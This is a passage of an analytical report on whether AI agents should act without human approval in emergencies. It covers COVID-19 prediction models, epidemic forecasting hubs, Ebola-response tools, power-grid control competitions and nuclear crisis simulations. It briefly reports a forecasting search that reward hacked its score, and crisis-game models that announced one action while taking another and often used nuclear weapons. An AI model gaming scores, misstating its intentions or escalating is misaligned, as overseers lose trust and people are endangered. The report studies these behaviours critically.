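The table compares these systems with an AI agent that could order any measure it judged useful in a blackout.

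| System | Trigger | Action | State it aims for | Why no one approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | A reading crosses a limit on at least two channels | Insert the control rods | Chain reaction stopped, with cooling still needed | Too little time |
| Auto GCAS | The projected path meets the ground | Pull up | Flying clear of the ground | Too little time, or an unconscious pilot |
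| Autoland | A button, or signs that the pilot can't fly | Fly to a suitable airport and land | Stopped on a runway | Possibly no able pilot |
| Load shedding | Frequency falls below a limit | Disconnect preset blocks | Demand matched to generation | Too little time |
| Open-ended AI agent | Its own reading of the situation | Anything its tools allow | Depends on the situation | Usually there is time and someone to ask |

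Engineers can also test the four existing systems piece by piece. They can feed a false pressure reading into one channel of a reactor's protection system, check that the logic responds correctly, and separately time how fast the rods fall. This works because each part has a specified job. A large AI model has no part that handles only hospitals or only false sensor readings, so passing one test is weaker evidence that it will pass the next.

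In *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) reviewed 198 studies and found that nuclear and chemical plants had used predefined rules to make decisions consistent and easy to audit, but with less flexibility. The persistent problems they list include how little researchers have done to verify decision algorithms.

An open-ended agent therefore meets almost none of the requirements. A measurable trigger, such as a falling grid frequency, could start it, but its next actions would still depend on its own judgement. The lack of a safe state may be the hardest problem to fix. A reactor can shut down and an aircraft can climb, but an agent managing an epidemic has no equivalent, because doing nothing lets the disease spread and closing everything causes other harm.

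Designers could make an agent more like the accepted systems by taking away most of its freedom. Autoland is an extreme example, since it can choose an airport but can't decide to do anything except land there. A grid company could similarly let an agent choose among twenty switching plans that engineers had written and tested in advance, and block all other commands. If the company then let the agent act without approval while the four conditions held, the prediction would be wrong. But the engineers would deserve part of the credit for the agent's success, which would be little reason to trust an agent that wrote its own plans.

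### Saves, failures and missing cases

Records of deployed systems show more clearly than trials that organisations have let machines act when lives were at stake. They are much worse evidence of how often the machines fail, because the published cases are not a random sample. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to publicise a saved pilot. Power-grid records are probably biased towards failures, since a blackout affecting a whole peninsula gets a 472-page report and a successful 33-minute separation gets much less attention.

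A list of accepted systems also leaves out the ones that did badly. Boeing's MCAS, software on the 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Like the systems in the table, it had a measurable trigger and a fixed action. False readings set it off on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software, including by making it compare two sensors. Anyone who studied only the successes might conclude that a measurable trigger and a fixed action were enough.

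The accepted systems alone also can't show why people accepted them. We would need to compare them with systems that have the same features but that people refused to automate. Spain's shunt reactors are nearly such a case. Voltage is easy to measure, connecting a reactor is a fixed action, and a fast cascade leaves no time for anyone to decide. Yet on the day of the blackout, operators had to switch the reactors by hand.

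## AI predictions checked against real epidemics

An epidemic unfolds over weeks, so health officials usually have time to decide how far to rely on AI. It also leaves a record of cases and deaths that anyone can check the AI's predictions against. COVID-19 is the only recent pandemic in which people applied many AI tools to a new disease.

### Models for diagnosing COVID-19 and predicting its course

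In the spring of 2020, when laboratory tests were scarce and hospitals were filling up, research groups rushed to build models that used a scan or blood sample to identify who had covid-19 or which patients were likely to get worse. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed these models and was updated as more appeared. By its final edition, the review had screened 126,978 titles and included 731 new models or tests of existing ones. It had stopped assessing the diagnostic models by then because laboratory tests had become widely available. It rated 545 of the 606 prognostic entries at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

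Bias here means a flaw in the design or analysis that probably makes a model look better than it is. One common flaw was to leave out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, and so had neither died nor recovered. Without them, the patients in the study no longer resembled the people a doctor would see on a ward. Many studies were also very small. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, an early edition of the review faulted all 50 models that predicted severity. One of those models used data from 27 patients.

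Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed only studies of machine learning on chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 62 passed their quality screening, and they judged none of the models in those 62 fit for clinical use. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* attributes this to datasets that were too small or too mixed, poorly integrated data, and insufficient validation.

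These were narrow models, and their scores don't predict what a general-purpose model could do with an X-ray in 2026. But most of the faults were in the data and the testing, and a better model wouldn't fix those.

### How an X-ray model can learn the wrong thing

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* explains one of the faults. Many teams took their images of infected and uninfected people from separate collections. In the simplified example below, the uninfected patients are all children, which is close to what Roberts and colleagues found in some studies.

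1. A team collects X-rays of infected adults from hospitals with an outbreak.
2. It also needs X-rays of people without COVID-19, so it takes them from an older collection, which happens to show children.
3. Training adjusts the program to use any difference that separates the two groups. An adult's ribcage is larger than a child's, which is much easier to detect than faint clouding in the lungs.
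4. The team tests the program on images it had set aside. These come from the same two collections, so the rule "adults are infected" gives the right answer every time.
5. A hospital then uses the program on adults, 20% of whom have COVID-19. The program flags all of them and is wrong about 80%.

Half of the people in the test were infected adults and half were uninfected children, so the test's overlap with the hospital's patients is only 0.2. The failure rate rises by 0.8, the largest increase possible with that mismatch.

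An obvious check is to test the program on images from elsewhere, and performance often fell in such tests. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes work by Pedrosa and colleagues in which models scored well within one dataset and much worse on another. DeGrave and colleagues warn that an outside test can miss the problem, because the new images may contain the same shortcut. They also found that models could learn shortcuts from better-collected data.

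### A hospital score in use before anyone had validated it

In the spring of 2020, dozens of hospitals used Epic's Deterioration Index on COVID-19 patients, although nobody had published evidence that it worked for these patients. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, had built the index before the pandemic. It combines vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations into a score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of getting worse.

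Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2021) later checked the index on 392 of these patients. If they picked one patient who deteriorated and one who didn't, the index gave the first a higher score 79% of the time. Of the patients who reached a high alarm threshold, 74% later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. But only 39% of all the patients who had one of these outcomes reached the threshold.

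The index was therefore somewhat useful, but a ward that relied on the alarm would have missed three in five of the patients its staff were trying to find. The hospitals could not have known either figure when they began.

The four conditions would have suggested more caution, because the disease was new and the tests were unrepresentative. But the index had the big advantage of already being in the hospitals' record systems. Murphy found that users of disaster robots also preferred familiar equipment. The score only indicated which patients clinicians should look at, so the case doesn't contradict the prediction about consequential actions, but it does show that an emergency can speed up the adoption of an untested tool.

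### The US forecast hub

Epidemic forecasters had a better way to find out who was right, because from 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from dozens of teams before anyone knew the outcome. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the hub's more recent format, in which each team predicts new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each prediction consists of 23 quantiles rather than a single number. One quantile, for example, is the figure that the team thinks admissions have a 90% chance of not exceeding.

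The hub then combines the teams' predictions into an ensemble. According to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025), the main version during the pandemic took the median of the eligible forecasts, weighting each equally. If five teams put the same quantile at 80, 90, 100, 120 and 400 admissions, the median is 100 and the average is 158, so one extreme forecast has little effect on the median. Another version gave more weight to teams with a good record. For comparison, the hub also ran a baseline whose central forecast for next week was this week's number.

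Scoring has to reward teams for being accurate and for being honest about their uncertainty. A pair of quantiles marks out an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the true number *y* with probability 1 − α. Its score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from *y* to the interval, if *y* falls outside it),

and lower is better. A 90% interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 if it contains the true number. If the true number is 130, the penalty is 20 × 10 and the score jumps to 240. A team can't escape the penalty by giving enormous intervals, because their width counts against it. The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines the scores of all 11 intervals with the error of the median forecast.

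The ensemble was rarely the best forecast in any one week but did well over time. It did much worse when the epidemic changed course. Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases made between August 2020 and December 2021. Most forecasts beat the baseline overall, but during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the true number of cases.

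A hospital most needs to know how many beds to prepare during a sudden rise, but a median is poorly suited to predicting one. If most teams extend the recent trend, the ensemble does too, and the one team that expects a sudden rise has no more influence than the team with the wild forecast of 400.

### A language model that writes forecasting programs

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which Aygün and colleagues built, uses a language model to write a forecasting program rather than to predict directly how many people will fall ill. ERA scores the program on past data, and the model then rewrites it to improve the score. A search procedure chooses which version to develop next, balancing versions that already score well against ones it has barely explored. The researchers can also supply ideas from published papers or have the system combine two existing methods.

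For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a program based on its performance over the preceding six weeks. ERA's forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble (lower is better). But Google computed ERA's forecasts after the season ended, using data available on 1 May 2025.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, show why this matters. Some hospitals report late or correct their numbers, so a week's admissions figure may change months later. The hub's teams had to work from the provisional figures, while Google's system used the corrected ones. If a state's figure for Christmas week was far too low at first, the teams started from a misleading number that Google's programs never received.

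Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure later changed:

| Later change in the latest figure | Google's average WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

A ratio below 1 means Google did better than the ensemble. Where the figure hardly changed, the two were level, which was still an achievement for Google. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations, those with the largest revisions, accounted for 20% of Google's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that almost all of the gain came from the corrected data. That may be slightly too strong, since Google also did 5% to 8% better where revisions were small. However, corrections to earlier weeks could explain this.

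PandemicLLM, a language model that Du and colleagues adapted for COVID-19, also has only retrospective results. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes how it combines written health policies and genetic data on virus variants with counts of cases and hospital admissions. It predicts how admissions will change one and three weeks ahead, using categories such as a moderate or substantial increase. One of its scoring measures accounts for the order of the categories, so when the actual increase is substantial, it penalizes a prediction of a moderate increase less than a prediction of a fall.

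Du and colleagues tested it on all 50 states over 19 months, and it did better than existing models. But with a language model, information about the future can leak into a test in another way. If the underlying model's training text includes news from after the forecast date, the model may have learned how the wave ended.

### Forecasts made in advance

Google then entered the live competition, which rules out both kinds of leak. According to Google Research, it began sending weekly forecasts to the flu challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in November 2025. It also joined the CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies and old people. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of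 the machine-written programs consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles. Bracher and Funk confirm that Google's ensemble topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. They say this doesn't conflict with their criticism, because Google had substantially revised the method and relative performance varies from season to season.

This is the strongest evidence for AI forecasting. One of the paper's co-authors, Nicholas Reich, also runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, but the hubs had collected the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so there was little room for favouritism. RSV was a useful test because there was little past data to learn from. In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale kept the system's search from reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

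One winter is still a small sample because the same wave passes through neighbouring states, so their results are correlated, like repeated simulator runs of one scenario. If the correlation between results were only 0.1, a season's 1,430 combinations of state and week would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

The early-warning agent *EpiGuard* (2026) has not had a comparable live test. It chooses among several forecasting models, writes reports, and stores successful procedures for reuse. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it used 12 weeks of historical case counts to forecast the next four weeks and detected the rise in cases before the official outbreak notice. One already known outbreak is weak evidence that it can give early warning. A proper test would also include places where no outbreak occurred and count the false alarms.

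### AI in the Ebola outbreak of 2026

In May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The outbreak had begun in February, according to *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026). Health workers had attributed some early cases to malaria or typhoid, and laboratories had at first tested for the more common type of Ebola.

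Better forecasting software would hardly have helped in those months, because a program that works from case counts can't detect cases that nobody has counted. Software that scans local news and clinic notes might have detected some of them.

Responders soon began using AI, mostly to handle information. In *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026), Richard Hatchett, who heads the vaccine coalition CEPI, described tools that compare the location of cases with areas of armed conflict, where contact tracers could be in danger. Responders also used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude to analyse digitised notes from community health workers' door-to-door visits. Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave* quotes a WHO emergencies director as saying that a situation report now takes an hour instead of a full day. The analysis identified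 possible hotspots, so the authorities could send supplies to high-risk areas early. The time saved is plausible, but it doesn't show how accurate the reports were.

The best-documented tool is the Latent Outbreak Visibility System (LOVS), which one person built and maintains with AI coding agents. It gathers public reports from many organisations, estimates where the disease may spread, and answers questions with citations. According to an account on Apolitical, a network for public servants, up to ten agents wrote code around the clock, and the tool was ready about a week after the outbreak was confirmed.

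LOVS also publishes dated forecasts, with mixed results. On 22 June it predicted more than 1,965 confirmed cases by 19 July, and the official count was 2,423. It also predicted more than 988 deaths, and there were 967.

Its most striking success came on 20 April, when an early version predicted at least one new laboratory-confirmed jump of a filovirus, the family that includes Ebola, from animals to people in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. The Bundibugyo outbreak was confirmed 24 days later. But this was Congo's 17th Ebola outbreak in 50 years, and other countries in the region have had their own, so such a prediction has a fair chance of coming true by luck. The virus had also been spreading since February, and the prediction gave nobody an earlier warning of where to look.

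The developer also compared recommendations from a June analysis with the response plan that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published at the end of July, and found substantial agreement. UNICEF had received the recommendations six weeks before publishing the plan, and the two documents drew on much of the same public evidence. The agreement therefore can't show whether the advice was right or whether it influenced the plan.

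Similar tools now do routine work outside the Ebola response. BEACON, a programme at Boston University, searches news and social media for early signs of outbreaks. Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026) reports that it covered more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year. At the CDC, nearly 10% of about 100 AI uses in 2025 involved agents, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. Staff use one agent to review literature, data and policy, a job that often takes them three or four hours.

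| Tool | Job | Who checks the output or decides |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Gathering information | Trained professionals verify each signal before release |
| Claude on Ebola field notes | Gathering information | Health authorities decide where to send supplies |
| LOVS | Gathering information, forecasting and recommending | The developer reviews the code and models; agencies decide what to do |
| The CDC's research agent | Gathering information | Subject experts, under the CDC's guidance |

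None of these tools carried out a consequential action. That fits the prediction, but only weakly, because nobody appears to have proposed letting any of them order a quarantine or allocate treatment. A stronger test would be a case where an agency had an AI agent that could do these things and decided whether to require approval for its actions.

Official advice points towards keeping people involved. The CDC advises health departments to avoid research agents when a task needs professional judgement, and ExecutiveGov's *CDC Releases AI Strategy for Public Health* (2026) reports that the agency wants experts to review what the agents produce. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also supports human oversight, even though the centre's researchers found that AI could combine scattered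 outbreak reports faster than people.

It is unclear how much a reviewer can check, because LOVS holds more than 7,000 cited claims and changes almost daily. One person reading each claim for one minute would need about three working weeks. The developer may have effective control over the statistical models but much less over the evidence that goes into them.

### Forecasters practise every winter, but nobody practises closures

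Unlike rescue crews, flu forecasters can test the systems they actually use on a real epidemic every winter. They submit predictions each week and soon find out how wrong they were, so rehearsal is frequent and volume is high. Accountability is light, because a poor forecast lowers a team's leaderboard ranking but doesn't close schools. The four conditions are therefore weak for this job, and people have let an AI system write and select the forecasting programs largely by itself. The light consequences alone might explain that freedom.

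Even for forecasting, seasonal flu is an incomplete rehearsal for a pandemic, because forecasters have many past flu seasons to learn from and none for a new virus. The hub's poor results while the major COVID-19 waves were growing suggest that several ordinary winters could mislead people about how a system would do in a pandemic.

Decisions to close schools or restrict travel can't be tested every year the way forecasts can be tested each flu season. Officials can discuss a closure in an exercise, but they can't shut a city's schools just to see what happens. Annual flu campaigns give officials practice at delivering vaccines, but not at allocating them when there is enough for everyone who wants one, because nobody has to decide which groups must wait. A named minister or health officer also has to answer for these decisions, so all four conditions hold much more strongly for them than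 for forecasting.

Germany nevertheless automated some closure decisions. Under its "emergency brake" law of April 2021, night curfews and other restrictions took effect in any district that reported more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people over seven days, for three days in a row. Schools had to stop teaching in person at 165. Parliament had fixed both the trigger and the action in advance, as engineers do for load shedding, so officials didn't decide in each district whether the restrictions were worthwhile. The law is an exception to the idea that slow emergencies always leave each decision to a person, although it applied a fixed rule and gave no discretion to a machine.

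*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) describes agents with far more discretion. Each agent represents a region. It fits a model of disease transmission to local data, simulates the next few weeks, and exchanges information with the other agents before they agree on changes to travel between regions. The researchers tested the agents as assistants to policymakers, using US data from April to December 2020.

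A test of an agent's proposed interventions is much harder to interpret than a test of forecasts. Researchers can compare a forecast of 500 admissions with the number of patients who arrived, but they can't observe how many infections a travel restriction would have prevented if no government imposed it in 2020. They have to estimate that with a transmission model, and the estimate is reliable only if the model is right about how people would have moved and infected one another.

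## Simulations of grid operation and nuclear confrontation

Researchers have tested AI in simulations of power grids and nuclear confrontations. Grids are easier to simulate than epidemics because electricity follows equations that engineers know well. Nuclear confrontations are much harder to simulate because nobody has equations for how an opponent would react to a threat. No two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other, so there is also no real outcome to compare with a simulation.

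### Checking a grid decision against physics

Suppose 100 MW flows from one substation to another over two parallel lines. The power divides in inverse proportion to each line's reactance, which is its opposition to changes in the current. If the second line has three times the reactance of the first, the first carries 75 MW and the second 25 MW. If the first line can safely carry only 70 MW and the second 50 MW, the first is overloaded even though the second has spare capacity.

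The operator could pay a power station to produce less. A cheaper option is topology control, which here means rearranging the connections inside the first substation so that a 60 MW generator feeds only the first line and a 40 MW generator feeds only the second. Both lines are then within their limits. But each generator now depends on a single line, so if the first line fails, the grid loses 60 MW of generation.

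Anyone with the same data can calculate these flows and check whether a program has relieved an overload. Finding a good arrangement is hard because a large grid has an enormous number of possible ones.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Since 2019, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network has tested programs that operate a simulated grid. In the first, programs ran the grid for several days in five-minute steps and earned points for keeping spare capacity on the lines, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). That grid had 20 lines and 5 generators. The 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

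Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe the competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, which attracted more than 300 participants. Each simulated week worked as follows:

1. Every five minutes, the program received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at each point, and how long any line had been out of service.
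2. It could rearrange connections, with more than 70,000 possible actions, or pay power stations to change their output. It could also try out an action's immediate effect before committing to it.
3. The simulator calculated the new flows. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected itself, which could overload other lines.
4. The run ended after 2,016 steps, or as soon as any customers lost their supply.

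In each test week, a program scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a program that took no action, 80 for completing the week, and 100 for completing it and cutting operating costs by a further 20%. Its final score was the average over 24 weeks, two from each month.

The competition had two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, programs faced a mix of renewable and conventional power that they hadn't seen in training. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu with little experience of power grids won both, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The organisers' expert system scored about 25 on the robustness track.

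Baidu's team was stuck at about 45 points on that track until ten days before the end, when it began training its program by evolution, making many slightly different versions and building on those that scored best. The winning average of 59 was still well short of the 80 points for completing a week, so the winning program probably let the grid black out in some of the test weeks. Marot and colleagues call one demonstration "super-human", but that describes performance in this game. Operators in a real control room also have to deal with faulty data, telephone calls and staff at other companies.

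Participants could train their programs on hundreds of years of simulated operation, far more than any human operator could experience. This solves the programs' shortage of practice, but no control-room staff took part in the runs, so the people who would work with the programs gained no practice from them.

The game also left out some of the worst features of real emergencies. Programs always had complete and correct data, so they never had to identify faulty sensors. The five-minute steps were too coarse to capture the fastest failures, such as the Iberian blackout, which went from the first voltage rise to collapse in 84 seconds.

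### Language models as grid engineers

The programs in these competitions could do only one job. More recently, researchers have connected general-purpose language models to grid simulators and asked them to do an engineer's work. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) lists several such systems from 2025 and 2026, including GridMind, PowerChain and PowerDAG. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) adds others, such as X-GridAgent. Judging by their titles, most aim to automate or assist grid analysis. Only GridAgent's title mentions grid control without also mentioning analysis or operations.

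A language model can write a convincing engineering report with wrong numbers. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to catch such errors. The agent receives data about a grid, a list of permitted actions, simulation tools and a limited number of checks. It must find problems, propose remedies and submit a report with its evidence. A separate program, which the agent can't see, then recalculates the physics and scores the report.

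The pilot by Mylonas and colleagues asks agents to find pairs of failures that would overload the grid. It uses a standard network with 39 connection points and 46 lines and transformers, any two of which could fail together, giving 1,035 possible pairs. An agent that can't check them all has to decide which pairs look dangerous. The researchers tested simple scripted programs, three language models that they ran on their own machines, and one model from OpenAI.

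This is a better test of competence than asking experts whether a report looks sensible. But the pilot's simplified equations model the flow of power and leave out voltage, so an agent could get a perfect score even if it couldn't handle voltage problems. The pilot also tests a study that engineers normally do at a desk, with time to check the result, which is quite different from directing a grid in an emergency.

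### Control-room tools that recommend

Designers of tools for real control rooms have mostly left the decision to people. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant based on the method Google DeepMind developed for chess and Go. When the simulated grid becomes unsafe, the assistant searches for sets of switching actions that would make it safe again and checks whether the grid would then survive the loss of any single component. It shows the probable result of each option to the operator, who makes the final choice.

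TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has gone further by putting a tool called GridOptions into use. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls it the first decision-support tool for topology control in real control rooms. Operators use it a day ahead to plan for congestion, meaning more power than the lines can safely carry. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions showed that even simple rearrangements of the grid could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%, but it covered only eight substations and was too slow for real-time use.

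*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that operators used to come up with all the remedies themselves and carry them out. GridOptions, a standalone program with a simple interface, now offers them a set of plans.

This seems to support the prediction, since people still approve every action, but it doesn't fit the four conditions well. Congestion is an everyday problem, so operators can use the tool often, and engineers can test it on situations much like those it will face. Volume, rehearsal and testing are all better than they would be for a blackout, so human control should be looser. Operators may still approve every action because the tool is new, or because someone has to answer for a mistake. A simpler explanation is that they have a day to decide, so requiring their approval has almost no downside.

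American trials are at an earlier stage. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. As part of this, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test AI with Amazon Web Services in the laboratory's own grid operations centre. AZoM, a science news site, reports that the tools will combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics, because language models sometimes produce fabricated information.

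The laboratory has announced plans but no results. Some proposed uses are close to the prediction's examples, such as helping operators decide where to shut off power during a wildfire. Todd Hay, a researcher there, wants the tools to give people information for making decisions. He also points out that people can't work at the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to AZoM. Only automatic protection could respond that fast.

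### No test of restoration

None of these tests covers restoring a grid after a total blackout. The competition can't include it because its game ends when the first customers lose power. Mylonas and colleagues start with a working grid, and GridOptions plans for the next day's congestion. The Pacific Northwest laboratory has announced only wildfire, hurricane and attack scenarios. Other researchers may have simulated restoration, but success in these tests is no evidence of skill at it.

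That leaves out the slow phase of a blackout, when people have time to approve each step and an agent that saved a few hours could do a lot of good. A simulator could include power stations that fail to start and telephones that stop working, but its designers would have to guess how often these failures happen, because few grids have ever had to restart from a complete shutdown.

### When many grid operators use AI

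Each of these tests has a single program or agent working on a grid. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, asked what might happen if many companies on the same grid used AI. In a working paper that had not been through formal peer review, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing economic model with two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much to take for their customers. A generator that produces *P* receives a payoff of

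−(α*P*² + β*P*) − λ|*M*|,

where α and β set its costs and *M* is the mismatch between supply and demand on the whole grid. The multiplier λ is large, so every operator suffers if the two don't match. Aggregators gain from consumption but pay the same penalty. At each step, the model picks one operator and lets it change its decision, unless a communication fault has cut it off.

Tapia and colleagues gave AI to a growing share of the operators and tested several possible benefits, including faster decisions and greater reliability. Only one, letting operators consider more options and more information, did any harm. With this benefit, the grid performed well at first, but its performance slipped as more operators used AI, and it eventually settled into a worse state than it could have reached. Operators without AI had a steadying effect.

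More options may have made things worse because operators in this kind of model usually choose a good option but sometimes choose a poor one. Suppose an operator is 20 times as likely to pick the best option as any particular alternative. With five options, it picks the best one 83% of the time (20/24). With fifty, it does so only 29% of the time (20/69). This explanation fits Tapia and colleagues' account, in which the harm depends on unrestricted options, many AI users and some chance of inefficient decisions. They suggest limiting what the AI can choose, which would have the same effect as giving an agent a short list of tested switching plans.

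RAND's article for general readers describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid". That description is generous, because the model adds up costs, revenues, supply and demand without calculating the flow on each line. Its result also depends on assumptions about how operators make decisions, which can't be checked against physics. The same article describes separate modelling of a bitterly cold week in Europe, in which software that automatically adjusted heating in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%, so the grid simulations should not be read as a general case against AI on the grid.

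### Language models in a nuclear crisis game

Assumptions about behaviour matter even more in a nuclear confrontation, where there is little else to simulate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

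In every turn, both sides went through the same steps:

1. The model wrote an assessment of the situation and of its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The game revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had acted more aggressively.

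The game also had accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. A side won by gaining enough territory or by being ahead when time ran out. Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine did not.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of its games with tactical nuclear use or worse | All-out nuclear war |
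|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins don't include games that models played against themselves. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield.

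GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, whereas without one it was restrained and lost every game against another model. It never chose all-out war, but twice it chose something close to it and the accident rule escalated that to all-out war. In one of those two games, it had described its nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets.

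Payne concludes that a model that looks safe without time pressure may not be safe with it. This is a useful warning for anyone testing AI for emergencies, but he acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he couldn't compare the same crisis with and without one. The 329 turns also provide much less evidence than 329 independent decisions would, because each turn depends on the ones before it.

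No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". The rules may explain part of it, because a side that makes a concession while its opponent does something more forceful loses territory. Both sides could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. Real leaders may gain from a concession, as in 1962, when the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. The designer of a crisis game has to decide whether aggression is rewarded, whereas the designer of a grid simulator can't decide that overloaded lines are harmless.

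### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, avoided this problem by having no winner. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model acts as an adviser and recommends one of five options:

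- no escalation;
- a threat of conventional force;
- the use of conventional force;
- a threat of nuclear force;
- the use of nuclear force.

The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

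In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the models were advising. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in how much countries rely on nuclear threats, rather than bias. The added sentences, one about a threat to the nation's survival and another about a strategic nuclear strike, had less effect. They raised the share by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models, and the change wasn't statistically significant for the other five.

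Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Testing a model only on escalation could therefore mislead an organisation about how the model would advise on a treaty.

One of the paper's worked examples mistakenly labels a military operation "no intervention" and taking no action "high intervention". This may be only a slip in the appendix, and it doesn't concern the escalation scenarios. But the researchers counted answers by label, so the same mistake in the data would affect the results. They have released the data, so others can check for it.

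The models in both studies are no longer new. The benchmark tested a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick. Several of the developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages apply only to the versions tested. Because the prompts are public, anyone can repeat the test on a newer model, whereas a one-off exercise for human experts is harder to repeat.

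### Why unstable answers matter without a correct one

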